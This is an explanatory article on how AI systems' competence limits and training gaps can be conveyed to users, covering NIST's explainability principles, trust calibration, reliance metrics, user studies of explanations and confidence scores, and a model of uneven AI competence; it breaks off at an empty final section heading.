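# Explaining an AI system's competence limits and training gaps to its users

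## What is explained when an AI system's limits are explained?

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who use, build and regulate them. Much of this research concerns single outputs. When loan software turns down an application, for example, the explanation lists the debts that counted most against the applicant. But a user may want to know more general things, such as what the software is good and bad at, which kinds of applicant its developers had little data on, and whether it would give the same result tomorrow. People need to know these limits because they seldom leave a decision entirely to the software. A doctor or a loan officer has to accept or override each recommendation, often without learning until much later which choice was right.

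### Three photographs

An example from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) shows how much these limits can differ. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical program that names the species of a bird in a photograph. If someone uploads a picture of an apple, the program should reply that it can't answer because it found no bird. If someone uploads a blurred picture of a bird, it should report that there is a bird but that the image is too poor to identify it.

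Both replies are examples of abstention: the system declines to answer because the input is outside its competence or because it is too unsure. They have different triggers, though. The apple lies outside the domain that the developers had in mind. The blurred bird lies inside it, but the program's confidence in its most likely answer falls below an internal threshold. (The program is a classifier, meaning that it sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, and confidence is the score it attaches to a category.)

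Another case, which NIST does not discuss, is a sharp, well-lit photograph of a rare bird. The species is on the program's list, but the developers had only twelve pictures of it, compared with several thousand of a common relative. The program may well output the relative's name at 95% confidence. No threshold would then stop the answer, and it would look to the user like any other.

The Future of Life Institute's *Comment Template for First Public Draft*, which the nonprofit sent to NIST in 2020 about the agency's draft principles, contains a related example. If every training picture of a cardinal was taken in summer at low resolution, while the pictures of a similar-looking species were taken in winter and are sharper, the program may mistake a cardinal in a winter scene for the other species. This can happen even if cardinals are not rare. Cardinals in winter are a training gap, which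 is a part of the range of possible inputs for which the system had few or no training examples. Such gaps are hard to spot from a list of species and picture counts, because each species may look well covered.

The apple, the blurred bird and the rare bird all lie beyond the program's competence limit, the boundary between the inputs it handles reliably and those it does not. What the user should do depends on the reason. The rare bird causes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce, so the user should ask an ornithologist and the developers should collect more pictures. The blurred bird causes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the case itself. More training pictures would not restore feather markings that the camera did not record. A second, sharper photograph would help, but that is a different input. Researchers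 have a formula that splits a model's total uncertainty into these two parts, and many real cases, such as a slightly blurred picture of a rare bird, contain both.

The Future of Life Institute objected to using a single confidence score to declare a system's limits because "many dimensions of uncertainty are blended into a scalar output". If a bird-identification program gives a score of 50%, the photograph might fall between two species the program has learned well, or it might resemble nothing in the training data. A photograph of an apple is a worse case, because an ordinary classifier treats its training categories as the only possibilities. Unless the developers add a check for pictures without birds, the program will rank one of the species highest.

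Scores that are accurate on average don't help much either, because the average can hide a gap in training. Developers check confidence calibration, which is how closely a program's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated program is right on 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence. Suppose the bird program gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and 900 of them are right, so its calibration at that level is perfect. Twenty of those photographs could still show the rare species, with all twenty labeled wrong, as long as the program got 900 of the other 980 right.

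Another kind of limit is instability, which means that results vary when somebody repeats or rewords the same question, or uses an equally accurate version of the model. The developers might train the bird program twice on the same pictures, shuffled differently, and get two versions that have the same overall accuracy but disagree about the rare bird. A user who sees only one version cannot notice the disagreement. Even a stable answer is not much evidence of a right one, because a program can mislabel the rare bird the same way every time.

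A justification of the answer would instead be a single-answer explanation (the literature says "local explanation"), which explains why the system gave one particular output. Phillips and colleagues describe the common tools. A saliency map colors the pixels that contributed most to the classification. A counterfactual describes a changed input for which the output would have been different. LIME, a widely used program, queries the model on inputs close to the original and fits a simple, readable model to the results. Applied to the rare bird, any of these might correctly show that the wing markings drove the label, but none would show that there were only twelve pictures.

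"Global" explanations, which describe a whole model rather than one output, aren't quite what users need either. Even a complete account of how a system computes its outputs does not identify where those outputs are wrong. For example, Phillips and colleagues give the coefficients of a regression as a simple global explanation, but a user could study every coefficient without finding out which ones rest on a handful of cases.

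### Knowledge limits among NIST's four principles

The bird program illustrates Knowledge Limits, one of four principles that NIST proposed for AI systems meant to be explainable. This principle requires a system to operate only in the conditions its developers designed it for, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence. The Explanation principle requires the system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. The other two principles, Meaningful and Explanation Accuracy, require that the intended audience can understand the explanation and that it correctly reflects how the system arrived at the output.

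Suppose a program misidentifies a rare bird and provides a saliency map with its answer. The map satisfies the Explanation principle by being an explanation, Meaningful because the user understands it, and Explanation Accuracy because the highlighted markings really did produce the label. Phillips and colleagues are explicit that the accuracy of an explanation is separate from the accuracy of the decision, so the program can satisfy all three principles while misinforming the user about the bird. These principles evaluate the explanation and, as Phillips and colleagues put it, "implicitly assume that a system is operating within the scope" of its design. Knowledge Limits concerns whether the system should have given an answer at all.

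The principle is worded somewhat loosely. Its summary says only that the system should not run outside its limits, while the longer discussion says that the system identifies and declares the cases it cannot handle. A program that returned a blank for the apple would satisfy the summary, but its user would learn very little. Neither version works for the rare bird, at least if a confidence threshold is the only warning sign available.

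The Future of Life Institute called Knowledge Limits "perhaps the most important principle offered in the document" and complained that other discussions of explainable AI often neglect it. The institute argued only briefly for this claim, saying that the principle helps developers and users spot a system's limitations before they cause significant harm. The case seems stronger than that, because a confident error can easily pass the other tests. The institute also asked NIST to call for more research, to name relevant subfields such as the detection of inputs unlike the training data, and to state that a score alone is inadequate.

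NIST's final text has little of this, though it keeps the confidence threshold in the bird example. In the chapter on evaluation, Phillips and colleagues cite dozens of studies that measure whether explanations are understandable or faithful, but they leave out knowledge limits because they know of little work on the subject. They also consider how well people would meet the principle. Most people, including experts, misjudge their own ability relative to others, yet people can gauge their confidence in a particular decision at better than chance. Describing one's general competence and sensing doubt about a particular case are evidently separate skills in people, and there is no obvious reason to expect an AI system that does one to do the other.

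The term later acquired a second use in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023). Item MAP 2.2, which myctrl.tools' *MAP-2.2* reproduces, calls for organizations to document a system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output. People read this documentation before using the system, whereas the bird program reports its limits when it is given a photograph.

### What users believe about a system

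Telling people about a system's limits only works if it changes what they believe. A mental model, a term psychologists have used for decades, is a user's working beliefs about what a system does, when it succeeds and when it fails. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) give an influential account of a good mental model for AI in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the explainable-AI program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. They write that it helps a user to interpret and predict a system's operation and to understand its "limits and boundary conditions". A successful explanation should therefore let the user predict which cases the system will get wrong as well as which it will get right.

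The studies Mueller and colleagues reviewed rarely tested this. Most gave participants justifications of single outputs and left them to work out how the system behaves in general, and few examined mental models directly. The reviewers also point out that the limits of a system change if it keeps learning after release, so a correct mental model can go out of date, a difficulty that better explanations cannot remove.

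Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned the idea into something one can measure. Take a model *h* that gives the output *h(x)* for an input *x*. Its error boundary is a function

*f*: (*x*, *h(x)*) → {T, F}

with the value T where the output is correct and F where it is not. The user's mental model, in its simplest form, is another function,

*m*: *x′* → {T, F}

with the value T where the user trusts the system to be correct. The prime matters. It marks the features that the human can see, and these may differ from the machine's: a doctor may know that a patient skips medication when the health record contains no trace of it. Where *m* is T and *f* is F, the user accepts a wrong output. Where *m* is F and *f* is T, the user throws away a right one.

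Developers can describe the function *f* to users but cannot give them *f* itself, because computing it for a new case would require already knowing the right answer. Bansal and colleagues use the example of a hospital classifier that always errs for young patients with low blood pressure. That statement is a failure pattern, a description in words of a group of inputs on which a system errs unusually often. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) studies statements of this general kind. Organizations can also teach them during onboarding, the training users get about a system's strengths and weaknesses before they work with it.

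*Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that a model can also be over- or underconfident, which Bansal and colleagues' definition does not capture because it maps only where the model is right or wrong. Mislabeling the rare bird counts as the same error whether the program is 95% or 40% confident, but the user is far more likely to be fooled at 95%.

Good mental models of an AI system seem to help users do more than decide when to ignore it. In the user study in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), participants played a combat game with AI agents that the researchers had sabotaged. Under set conditions the agent stopped attacking and merely moved toward the enemy, for example when an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player's side had an odd number of marines. Participants with better mental models made better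 choices about when to switch the agent on. They could also compensate for its faults, for instance by using their own units to lure the enemy out of that quadrant. The faults were planted and followed clear rules, which is about the most favorable setting one could design. Faults that were not planted, such as errors on cardinals in winter, are harder to discover.

Beliefs about a system affect how much people trust it. The standard reference on trust, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), predates modern machine learning and reviews research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery. It opens with examples of people relying too much and too little on automation. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper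 mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior, because other factors also affect reliance. For example, an operator may trust the automation but not have time to engage it.

They call a good match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities "calibration", a term they credit to earlier work, including a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir. They add two conditions. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability; it is poor if a large drop in capability barely changes the user's trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. The term "calibrated trust" now combines these ideas and means trust that rises and falls with the system's actual reliability on the task at hand. Someone who trusts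 the bird program "about 90%" for every photograph may be exactly right on average and will still accept the wrong name for the rare bird.

Explaining a system's limits can apparently reassure users rather than help them judge how much to trust it. Mueller and colleagues quote a 2003 finding by Dzindolet and colleagues that once people knew why a decision aid might err, they trusted it more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

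### Counting overreliance and underreliance

Researchers measure effects on users' reliance by counting decisions, because asking users how much they trust a system will not reveal these effects. Overreliance is accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. If an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and a user accepts 75 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, there are 15 cases of overreliance and 5 of underreliance.

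| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 75 | 15 |
| User rejects | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 20 |

The user rejected 5 of the AI's 80 correct answers, so underreliance is about 6%, and accepted 15 of its 20 wrong answers, so overreliance is 75%. Yet the user agreed with the AI in 90 of 100 cases. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight reported this kind of agreement rate. They argue that it cannot show whether reliance was appropriate because it ignores whether the advice was correct. If the task is a yes-or-no question, so that rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one, the user gains five correct decisions by rejecting wrong answers and loses five by rejecting correct ones. The user therefore makes 80 correct decisions, the same number as the AI alone.

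The count does not distinguish users who deferred to the AI's wrong answer from users who made the same mistake independently. To tell them apart, experimenters record the user's answer before showing the AI's, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes newer measures that rely on this first answer. They cover only the cases where either the user's first answer or the AI's advice was right and the other was wrong.

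Suppose the user above, working alone, was right on 60 of the 80 cases the AI got right and 8 of the 20 it got wrong. Of the 15 wrong AI answers the user accepted, 12 matched the user's own first answer, and only 3 replaced a correct one. Overreliance is 37.5% if those 3 are divided by the 8 cases in which the user started with a correct answer and the AI was wrong. An appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review gives another formula, which divides by all initial disagreements. Here there are 28 (20 where the AI was right and the user wrong, and 8 where the reverse was true), so overreliance is 3 in 28, or about 11%. The same hundred decisions therefore give a score of 75%, 37.5% or about 11%, depending on the formula, so a reader comparing figures from different experiments has to check the denominator first.

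Some researchers measure results instead of these rates. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that test only whether the human and the AI together do better than the human alone. By that standard the imaginary user did well, going from 68 correct decisions to 80, but accepting every answer unread would also have led to 80.

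## Do explanations of single answers show users what a system cannot do?

An explanation of one answer can expose a system's limits. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a spot outside the lung. A doctor who sees that has good reason to ignore the diagnosis. But Fok and Weld think such obvious errors are rare, because an AI system can easily reach a bad decision for a reason that looks credible.

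### Why explanations look alike on both sides of the limit

Many explanation methods divide an output among the input's features. Shapley values, a common method borrowed from game theory, do this so that the shares add up:

*f(x)* = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here *f(x)* is the model's output for case *x*, φ₀ is its average output, and each other term is the share credited to one feature. Suppose a model predicts a 90% chance that a person earns over $50,000, against an average of 25%. The explanation might credit 30 points to marriage, 20 to education and 15 to occupation. The method defines the shares so that, for any input, they and the average add up to the output. As with the rare bird, the explanation would not show whether the model had learned from thousands of similar cases or from a dozen.

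Highlighted words have the same weakness. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a film review opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A program labels the review positive and highlights the opening. The highlights may correctly show why the program chose that label, but a reader who looks only at them will agree with it.

It is easy to write reasons for a wrong answer too. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with questions from the US law-school admission test (LSAT) that required an argument for every answer option. The researchers condensed the arguments for the right options from a preparation book and wrote the ones for the wrong options themselves, in the same tone and at similar length. Language models produce reasons for wrong answers without being asked to. In an example from *How Long Reasoning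 Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), a model first links Green Day's song "21 Guns" to the wrong album, and the rest of its reasoning follows plausibly from that mistake.

### A system that could not see color

In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) asked people what they thought an AI system could do, whereas most experiments on explanations measure whether people accept answers. They used three programs, NLX-GPT, Uni-NLX and PJ-X, that answer a question about a picture and add a short explanation. All three are long obsolete, and the first two build on a slimmed-down version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The pictures were everyday photographs and computer-generated scenes of simple objects such as cubes and spheres.

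The researchers fed half of the pictures to the programs in grayscale. Participants saw every picture in color and did not know about the switch. To tie the errors to the missing color, the researchers kept only items that a program answered correctly in color and wrongly in grayscale. Of the 160 participants, 80 saw answers alone and 80 saw answers with explanations. Each person judged 32 of the 128 items, rating on a scale from 1 to 5 whether the system recognized colors, shapes and materials, understood the scene, and was competent overall.

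People who read the explanations rated the system's color recognition higher. If the explanations had exposed the defect, those ratings should have been lower, or at least no higher. The table gives the ratings for grayscale input, averaged over the combinations of program and picture type.

| Ability rated | Answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Colors | 1.74 | 2.20 |
| Shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 |
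| Materials | 1.88 | 2.52 |
| General scene | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Overall competence | 1.71 | 2.05 |

Participants marked the grayscale answers as wrong in 88% of judgments without explanations and 90% with them, so the explanations did not mislead them about the answers. Their opinion of the system still rose, probably in part because of how the explanations were worded. Asked for the season in one photograph, a program with grayscale input answered fall, "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". A text generator can guess that trees are green without any color input, and in other items the question itself named the color. A reader who sees the right color word will naturally assume that the program saw the color.

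The higher rating for shapes may be justified, since the programs could still recognize shapes. Color was also the lowest-rated of the four specific abilities in both groups, and the gap between the ratings for color and shapes grew slightly with explanations, from 0.43 to 0.57 points. So the explanations may have helped people locate the fault a little better while making the whole system look better than it was.

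Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations raise perceived competence regardless of actual performance, but their data show this increase only where the system was failing. When the programs received color, ratings were already above 4 and explanations did not raise them overall. For PJ-X, explanations lowered the color rating from 4.38 to 3.80. Participants also saw a mixture of programs and conditions, so they could not get to know any one system.

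### Explanations compared with confidence scores

A plain confidence score may be a better warning. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an experiment in which 72 participants guessed from facts such as age and occupation whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. They then chose between their own guess and a model's. Some saw the model's confidence as a frequency, for instance that it was right 8 times out of 10 on similar people. Those participants chose the model's guess more often when its confidence was above 80%. Participants without the score chose it at about the same rate whether its confidence was high or low. The effect held even when participants had to choose without seeing the model's guess.

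A second experiment replaced the confidence score with a bar chart of Shapley values, and people's choices no longer tracked the model's confidence. Only nine people took part, too few to rule out a moderate benefit, but the difference between them and the nine comparable participants who saw confidence scores was statistically significant. In theory the chart contained the same information, since bars that nearly cancel out mean an uncertain prediction. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people instead looked at whether the biggest bar made sense. That bar was often marital status, which is a sensible predictor of income whether or not the model is confident.

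Neither aid made the final decisions more accurate. Participants were right about 65% of the time on their own, and the model 75%. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so knowing when to doubt the model did not give them a better answer.

The 2020 study by Bansal and colleagues was far larger. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and kept about 100 for each condition after screening. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer LSAT questions. The AI was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. The researchers picked cases on which it was roughly as accurate as people, with 84% correct on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT. Every group with AI help saw a confidence score, so the experiment measured what explanations add to that score.

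Adding explanations to the AI's confidence score did not significantly change people's overall accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations made people agree with the AI more whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose when it was right and fell when it was wrong, leaving the average about the same.

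Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, highlighting the evidence for its label improved people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing its confidence score. Participants got feedback on every case, and Bansal and colleagues think most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews and discounted its advice after seeing a few. If so, the improvement came mostly from people's own knowledge of books and language rather than from the explanations.

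### When explanations make answers cheap to check

Explanations can reduce overreliance if they make a wrong answer easier to catch. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted the path to that exit, and the path ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

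In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between effort and reward. Solving a small maze is about as easy as checking a suggested path, so the highlighted path saves little work, but in a large maze it saves a lot.

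Their other studies, which brought the total to 731 people, support this account. A path written out in words ("left, up, right") did no better than the suggestion alone, presumably because following it was tedious. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance. When the path changed color after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version.

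Mazes are a favorable case for explanations because the researchers guaranteed that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, whereas Sieker's programs named colors they had never received. Software that can detect when its path crosses a wall could discard the path instead of coloring it. Participants could catch individual errors, but they could not discover a competence limit because the system had none. The researchers had spread its errors over long, medium and short solutions so that nobody would notice a pattern.

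Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the Bansal experiments, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For example, a person can verify where Albert Einstein was born from a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. Highlighted words in a film review aren't enough to verify whether the review is positive, and no explanation lets a judge verify whether a defendant will commit another crime.

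Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five where they judged that it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, there was no such gain. In the remaining three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, the gain was just as large without explanations. This is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results had come out. Results from the smaller mazes also suggest that being able to check is not enough, because checking has to save enough effort for people to bother.

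Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant whether the explanation of a single decision truthfully describes how the AI reached its answer. An invented justification will do if the user can verify it. That seems right for catching a wrong answer, but it means a very useful explanation may reveal nothing about what the system can do in general.

### Is it enough to know where a system errs?

*Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, by the philosopher John Dorsch and the computer scientist Maximilian Moll, argues that the alternative of telling users directly where the system fails (its error boundaries) is not enough. Dorsch and Moll point out that people trust their cars without knowing the technical conditions under which the engine would fail to start. They also think that a theory built on error boundaries can't explain why other kinds of information help. For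 example, knowing that a model is 90% confident in one prediction does not tell users where it generally goes wrong. Users who learn a counterfactual, such as that a loan program would have approved an applicant with an income of $60,000 instead of $50,000, still don't know whether the program made a mistake.

Dorsch and Moll propose that a decision aid should work like an "epistemic quasi-partner", a source of expertise that people treat somewhat like a colleague although it can't bear responsibility. They imagine two hikers at a fork in the trail, one who knows the mountains and one who knows only how to use navigation technology. If they disagree, the first hiker will want to know the second's reasons, how the advice would change if things were different, and how confident the second is. Dorsch and Moll conclude that software should also provide reasons, counterfactuals and its level of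 confidence.

The answer depends on how success is judged. Dorsch and Moll start from calibrated trust, but to keep the argument short they compare theories by how well they account for perceived trustworthiness. The car example meets that standard because drivers trust their cars, but it doesn't show that drivers know when to stop trusting them. The explanations in Sieker and colleagues' experiment also succeeded if judged by perceived trustworthiness, because they improved people's opinion of a system that couldn't see color.

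The evidence for the three ingredients is also uneven:

- **Reasons.** The arguments in the LSAT experiment were reasons in plain language, prepared by a person, and they made people more likely to accept wrong answers.
- **Counterfactuals.** Dorsch and Moll cite a 2022 study by Le and colleagues in which people made more accurate predictions after seeing how a model's confidence would change if, say, a married person were divorced. The comparison group saw no explanation at all.
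- **Confidence.** The finding that scores help people calibrate their trust comes from Zhang's 72 participants, but the claim that scores work better than feature charts leans on the experiment with nine.

Dorsch and Moll recognize the danger of blind trust. They suggest showing confidence together with other explanations, or only after users have made their own decision. These precautions don't help much with a training gap, because the explanations and the confidence all come from the same model. If the second hiker's map is wrong about this valley, that hiker can sincerely offer a reason, a counterfactual and 90% confidence, and still send both hikers the wrong way.

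They are right on the narrower point that a description of limits is not enough by itself. Zhang's participants had a usable signal of when to doubt the model, but their decisions did not improve because they had no better answer to replace the model's. But users may still need such a description. Fok and Weld mention that a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but can err in snowy landscapes, where experienced photographers often override it. Those photographers know when the automatic setting tends to fail and how to set the exposure by hand, and an explanation of one particular exposure would add little to what they know. Zhang and colleagues recommended that researchers try more explicit descriptions of where a model errs or has low confidence.

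### Do the older findings hold for language models?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which might seem to let users judge an answer by reading that reasoning. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly had results similar to those of older ones, though less consistently, and they used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) is the closest parallel to the grayscale experiment. In this study, 752 people screened job candidates with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first 20 rounds, both the participants and the AI had ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, the strongest predictor of who should be hired, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it.

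Participants used this information. Those who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time in the first phase and 77.3% in the second. Participants who saw its reasoning agreed more often than that in the second phase, 81.3% of the time with a brief version and 81.7% with a long one. Their accuracy also improved less between phases, by 16.2 and 15.0 percentage points, compared with 18.2 without reasoning. Part of that difference may come from higher initial accuracy, because Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly helped accuracy when people and AI had the same information. Telling people about a limit had a larger effect here than showing them reasoning, but the reasoning made the message less effective.

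Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves. High-school graduates judged answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, to hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers. The researchers split the 125 participants into five groups of 25 and showed each group different material alongside the answers. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

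| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers regardless of correctness. In their results, however, the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2. People who saw it judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as those who saw both sides and more than the 53.8% for those who saw only the answer, but they were no better at catching errors. The two-sided version reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, by 6 points, but this could be chance because each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. According to Palod and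 colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations raise reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies reduce reliance on wrong ones.

Some flaws in written reasoning are much harder to spot than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning that GPT-4V, a 2023 model, had written about moral situations shown in pictures. They gave one case to each of 800 people and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. People flagged 69% of the chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those that left out an important step or fact. They also flagged 15.5% of the chains without a planted error. A confident tone made people less likely to notice errors but hardly changed their trust or their agreement with the verdict. Although the right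 verdict in a moral case is often debatable, it is less debatable whether a chain leaves something out. Omissions matter most for competence limits, because a model that lacks a piece of knowledge will usually leave it out of its reasoning with no sign that it is missing.

The argument about checking, including the importance of effort, seems to apply here too. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display a model's reasoning, people judged about 90% of answers correctly with every display, but the answers were easy to verify. Some participants became more doubtful when they saw the model repeatedly check its work, while most said that understanding the reasoning made them more confident. Links to sources can help people check harder answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarizes experiments suggesting that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but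 citations can also increase trust when the cited material gives weak support. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that connects each claim in an answer about scholarly papers to its evidence. Its 26 participants trusted the language model less than with an ordinary interface, yet relied on its answers about as much. Several were short of time and edited little of what the model had written.

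## Can users learn the limits from experience?

The photographers who override their camera in snow learned its limits on their own, by taking pictures, seeing which ones came out too dark, and working out why. Users of an AI system might do the same if they find out about its errors and those errors follow a pattern they can spot.

An AI system's limits are harder to learn from experience than a camera's because its competence is uneven, or "jagged". A system may do one task well and fail at another that looks just as easy. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI help improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar.

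### A bridge with uneven spans

Gans, an economist, uses a mathematical model to explain why average scores mislead the users of such a system. In the model, all tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number that changes randomly along the line. The difference between two tasks' answers has a variance equal to the distance between the tasks.

The system knows the correct answer only at certain points. These stand for whatever makes it reliable on a task, such as training examples or documents it can look up. For a task *x* between two neighboring known points *a* and *b*, the system draws a straight line between the two known answers and reads off the value at *x*. This is the best guess available, and its expected squared error is

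(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. Its average over the gap is a sixth of that length.

Gans compares the known points to the supports of a bridge, with planks that sag more on longer spans. Suppose that spans of 2 and 8 meters alternate. An engineer who lists the spans finds an average of 5 meters. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is

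0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is like the engineer's list if it draws one question from each gap, regardless of its width. Users' tasks fall mostly in the wide gaps, so users see more errors than they would expect from the benchmark score.

Doubling the number of supports would cut the spans to 1 and 4 meters, making the bridge safer but no more even. The walker's average would fall from 6.8 to 3.4 meters, but it would still be 36% above the engineer's average, which would fall from 5 to 2.5. The walker would also still spend 80% of the time on long spans.

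### What it is worth to see the gaps

To work out when people should use such a system, Gans sets the value of an error-free answer at 1 and the value of doing without the system at 0. An answer with expected error *e* is worth 1 − *e*/*q*, where *q* is the error at which the system stops being useful. The threshold *q* is lower when mistakes do more harm or are harder to check.

A user who cannot see the gaps has to use the system for everything or for nothing, and the better choice depends on the average error. If the known points lie at random, with λ points per unit of length on average, the average gap is 1/λ. The average gap around a *task* is twice as long, 2/λ, because tasks land in long gaps more often. The average error is a sixth of that, or 1/(3λ), so blind use pays if

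*q* ≥ 1/(3λ)

On the original bridge, the average error is 6.8/6, or about 1.13. A user with *q* = 1, who could tolerate an average span of up to 6 meters, should therefore stay off, although the engineer's 5 meters would suggest crossing. Gans's formulas give this user the following payoffs.

| What the user does | Share of tasks given to the system | Average payoff per task |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the system for everything | 100% | −0.13 |
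| Never uses it | 0% | 0 |
| Sees which span a task is on, uses short spans only | 20% | 0.13 |
| Sees the expected error of every task | 43% | 0.24 |

The user in the last row also gets some value from the long spans, because the planks there are firm enough within about 1.2 meters of a support. Making the weak spots visible therefore makes the system worth having for a user who should otherwise reject it, even though the system itself is no better.

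When the points are placed at random, seeing the gaps helps users most at the threshold, where using the system without seeing them just breaks even. At that point, seeing the gaps gains users about a third of the value they would get from perfect answers on every task. It helps less far below the threshold, because few tasks are safe enough to give the system, and far above it, because few are bad enough to avoid.

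Users normally have to discover the gaps by trying tasks and checking the results. Gans assumes that users learn something about similar tasks from each check, and less about distant ones, and derives a ceiling on their remaining uncertainty if they always test the task they are least sure about. For a moderately rough pattern of reliability, halving that ceiling takes about 4 times as many checks if tasks differ in two ways, and about 32 times as many if they differ in eight. A user with a narrow, repetitive job can therefore learn a system's limits much faster than one who asks it about everything. The ceiling guarantees a minimum speed of learning for users who test this carefully, and they may learn faster, even though Gans calls the result a "speed limit".

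### Which assumptions carry the result

The model contains no data, so its conclusions are only as good as its assumptions. The exact error formula needs answers that wander at random, but the gap between benchmark and experience does not. Gans shows that the average error is

(1 + CV²) / (6λ)

where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. Evenly spaced points have a CV of 0 and cause no penalty. Random ones have a CV of 1, which doubles the error. The bridge has a CV of 0.6, hence the 36%.

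The assumption that users' tasks fall evenly along the line is more doubtful. People write most about the subjects that others ask about, so training data and users' questions probably cluster in the same places. Users would then spend more of their time in short gaps, and a benchmark with one question per gap could even make the system look worse than they find it. The inspection paradox applies best to people with unusual tasks, who also have the fewest other users to warn them.

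Gans also comes close to assuming that growth leaves the unevenness unchanged, by defining scaling as adding more known points in the same random way. A developer who chooses where to add them can do better. One extra support in the middle of the 8-meter span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 meters and cuts the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.6 meters. The same support in the middle of the 2-meter span leaves spans of 1, 1 and 8 meters and cuts the average only to 6.6. The average on the engineer's list is 3.3 meters in both cases, so a developer who aims for a good score on that kind of benchmark has no reason to divide the long span first.

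### Patterns people learn and patterns they miss

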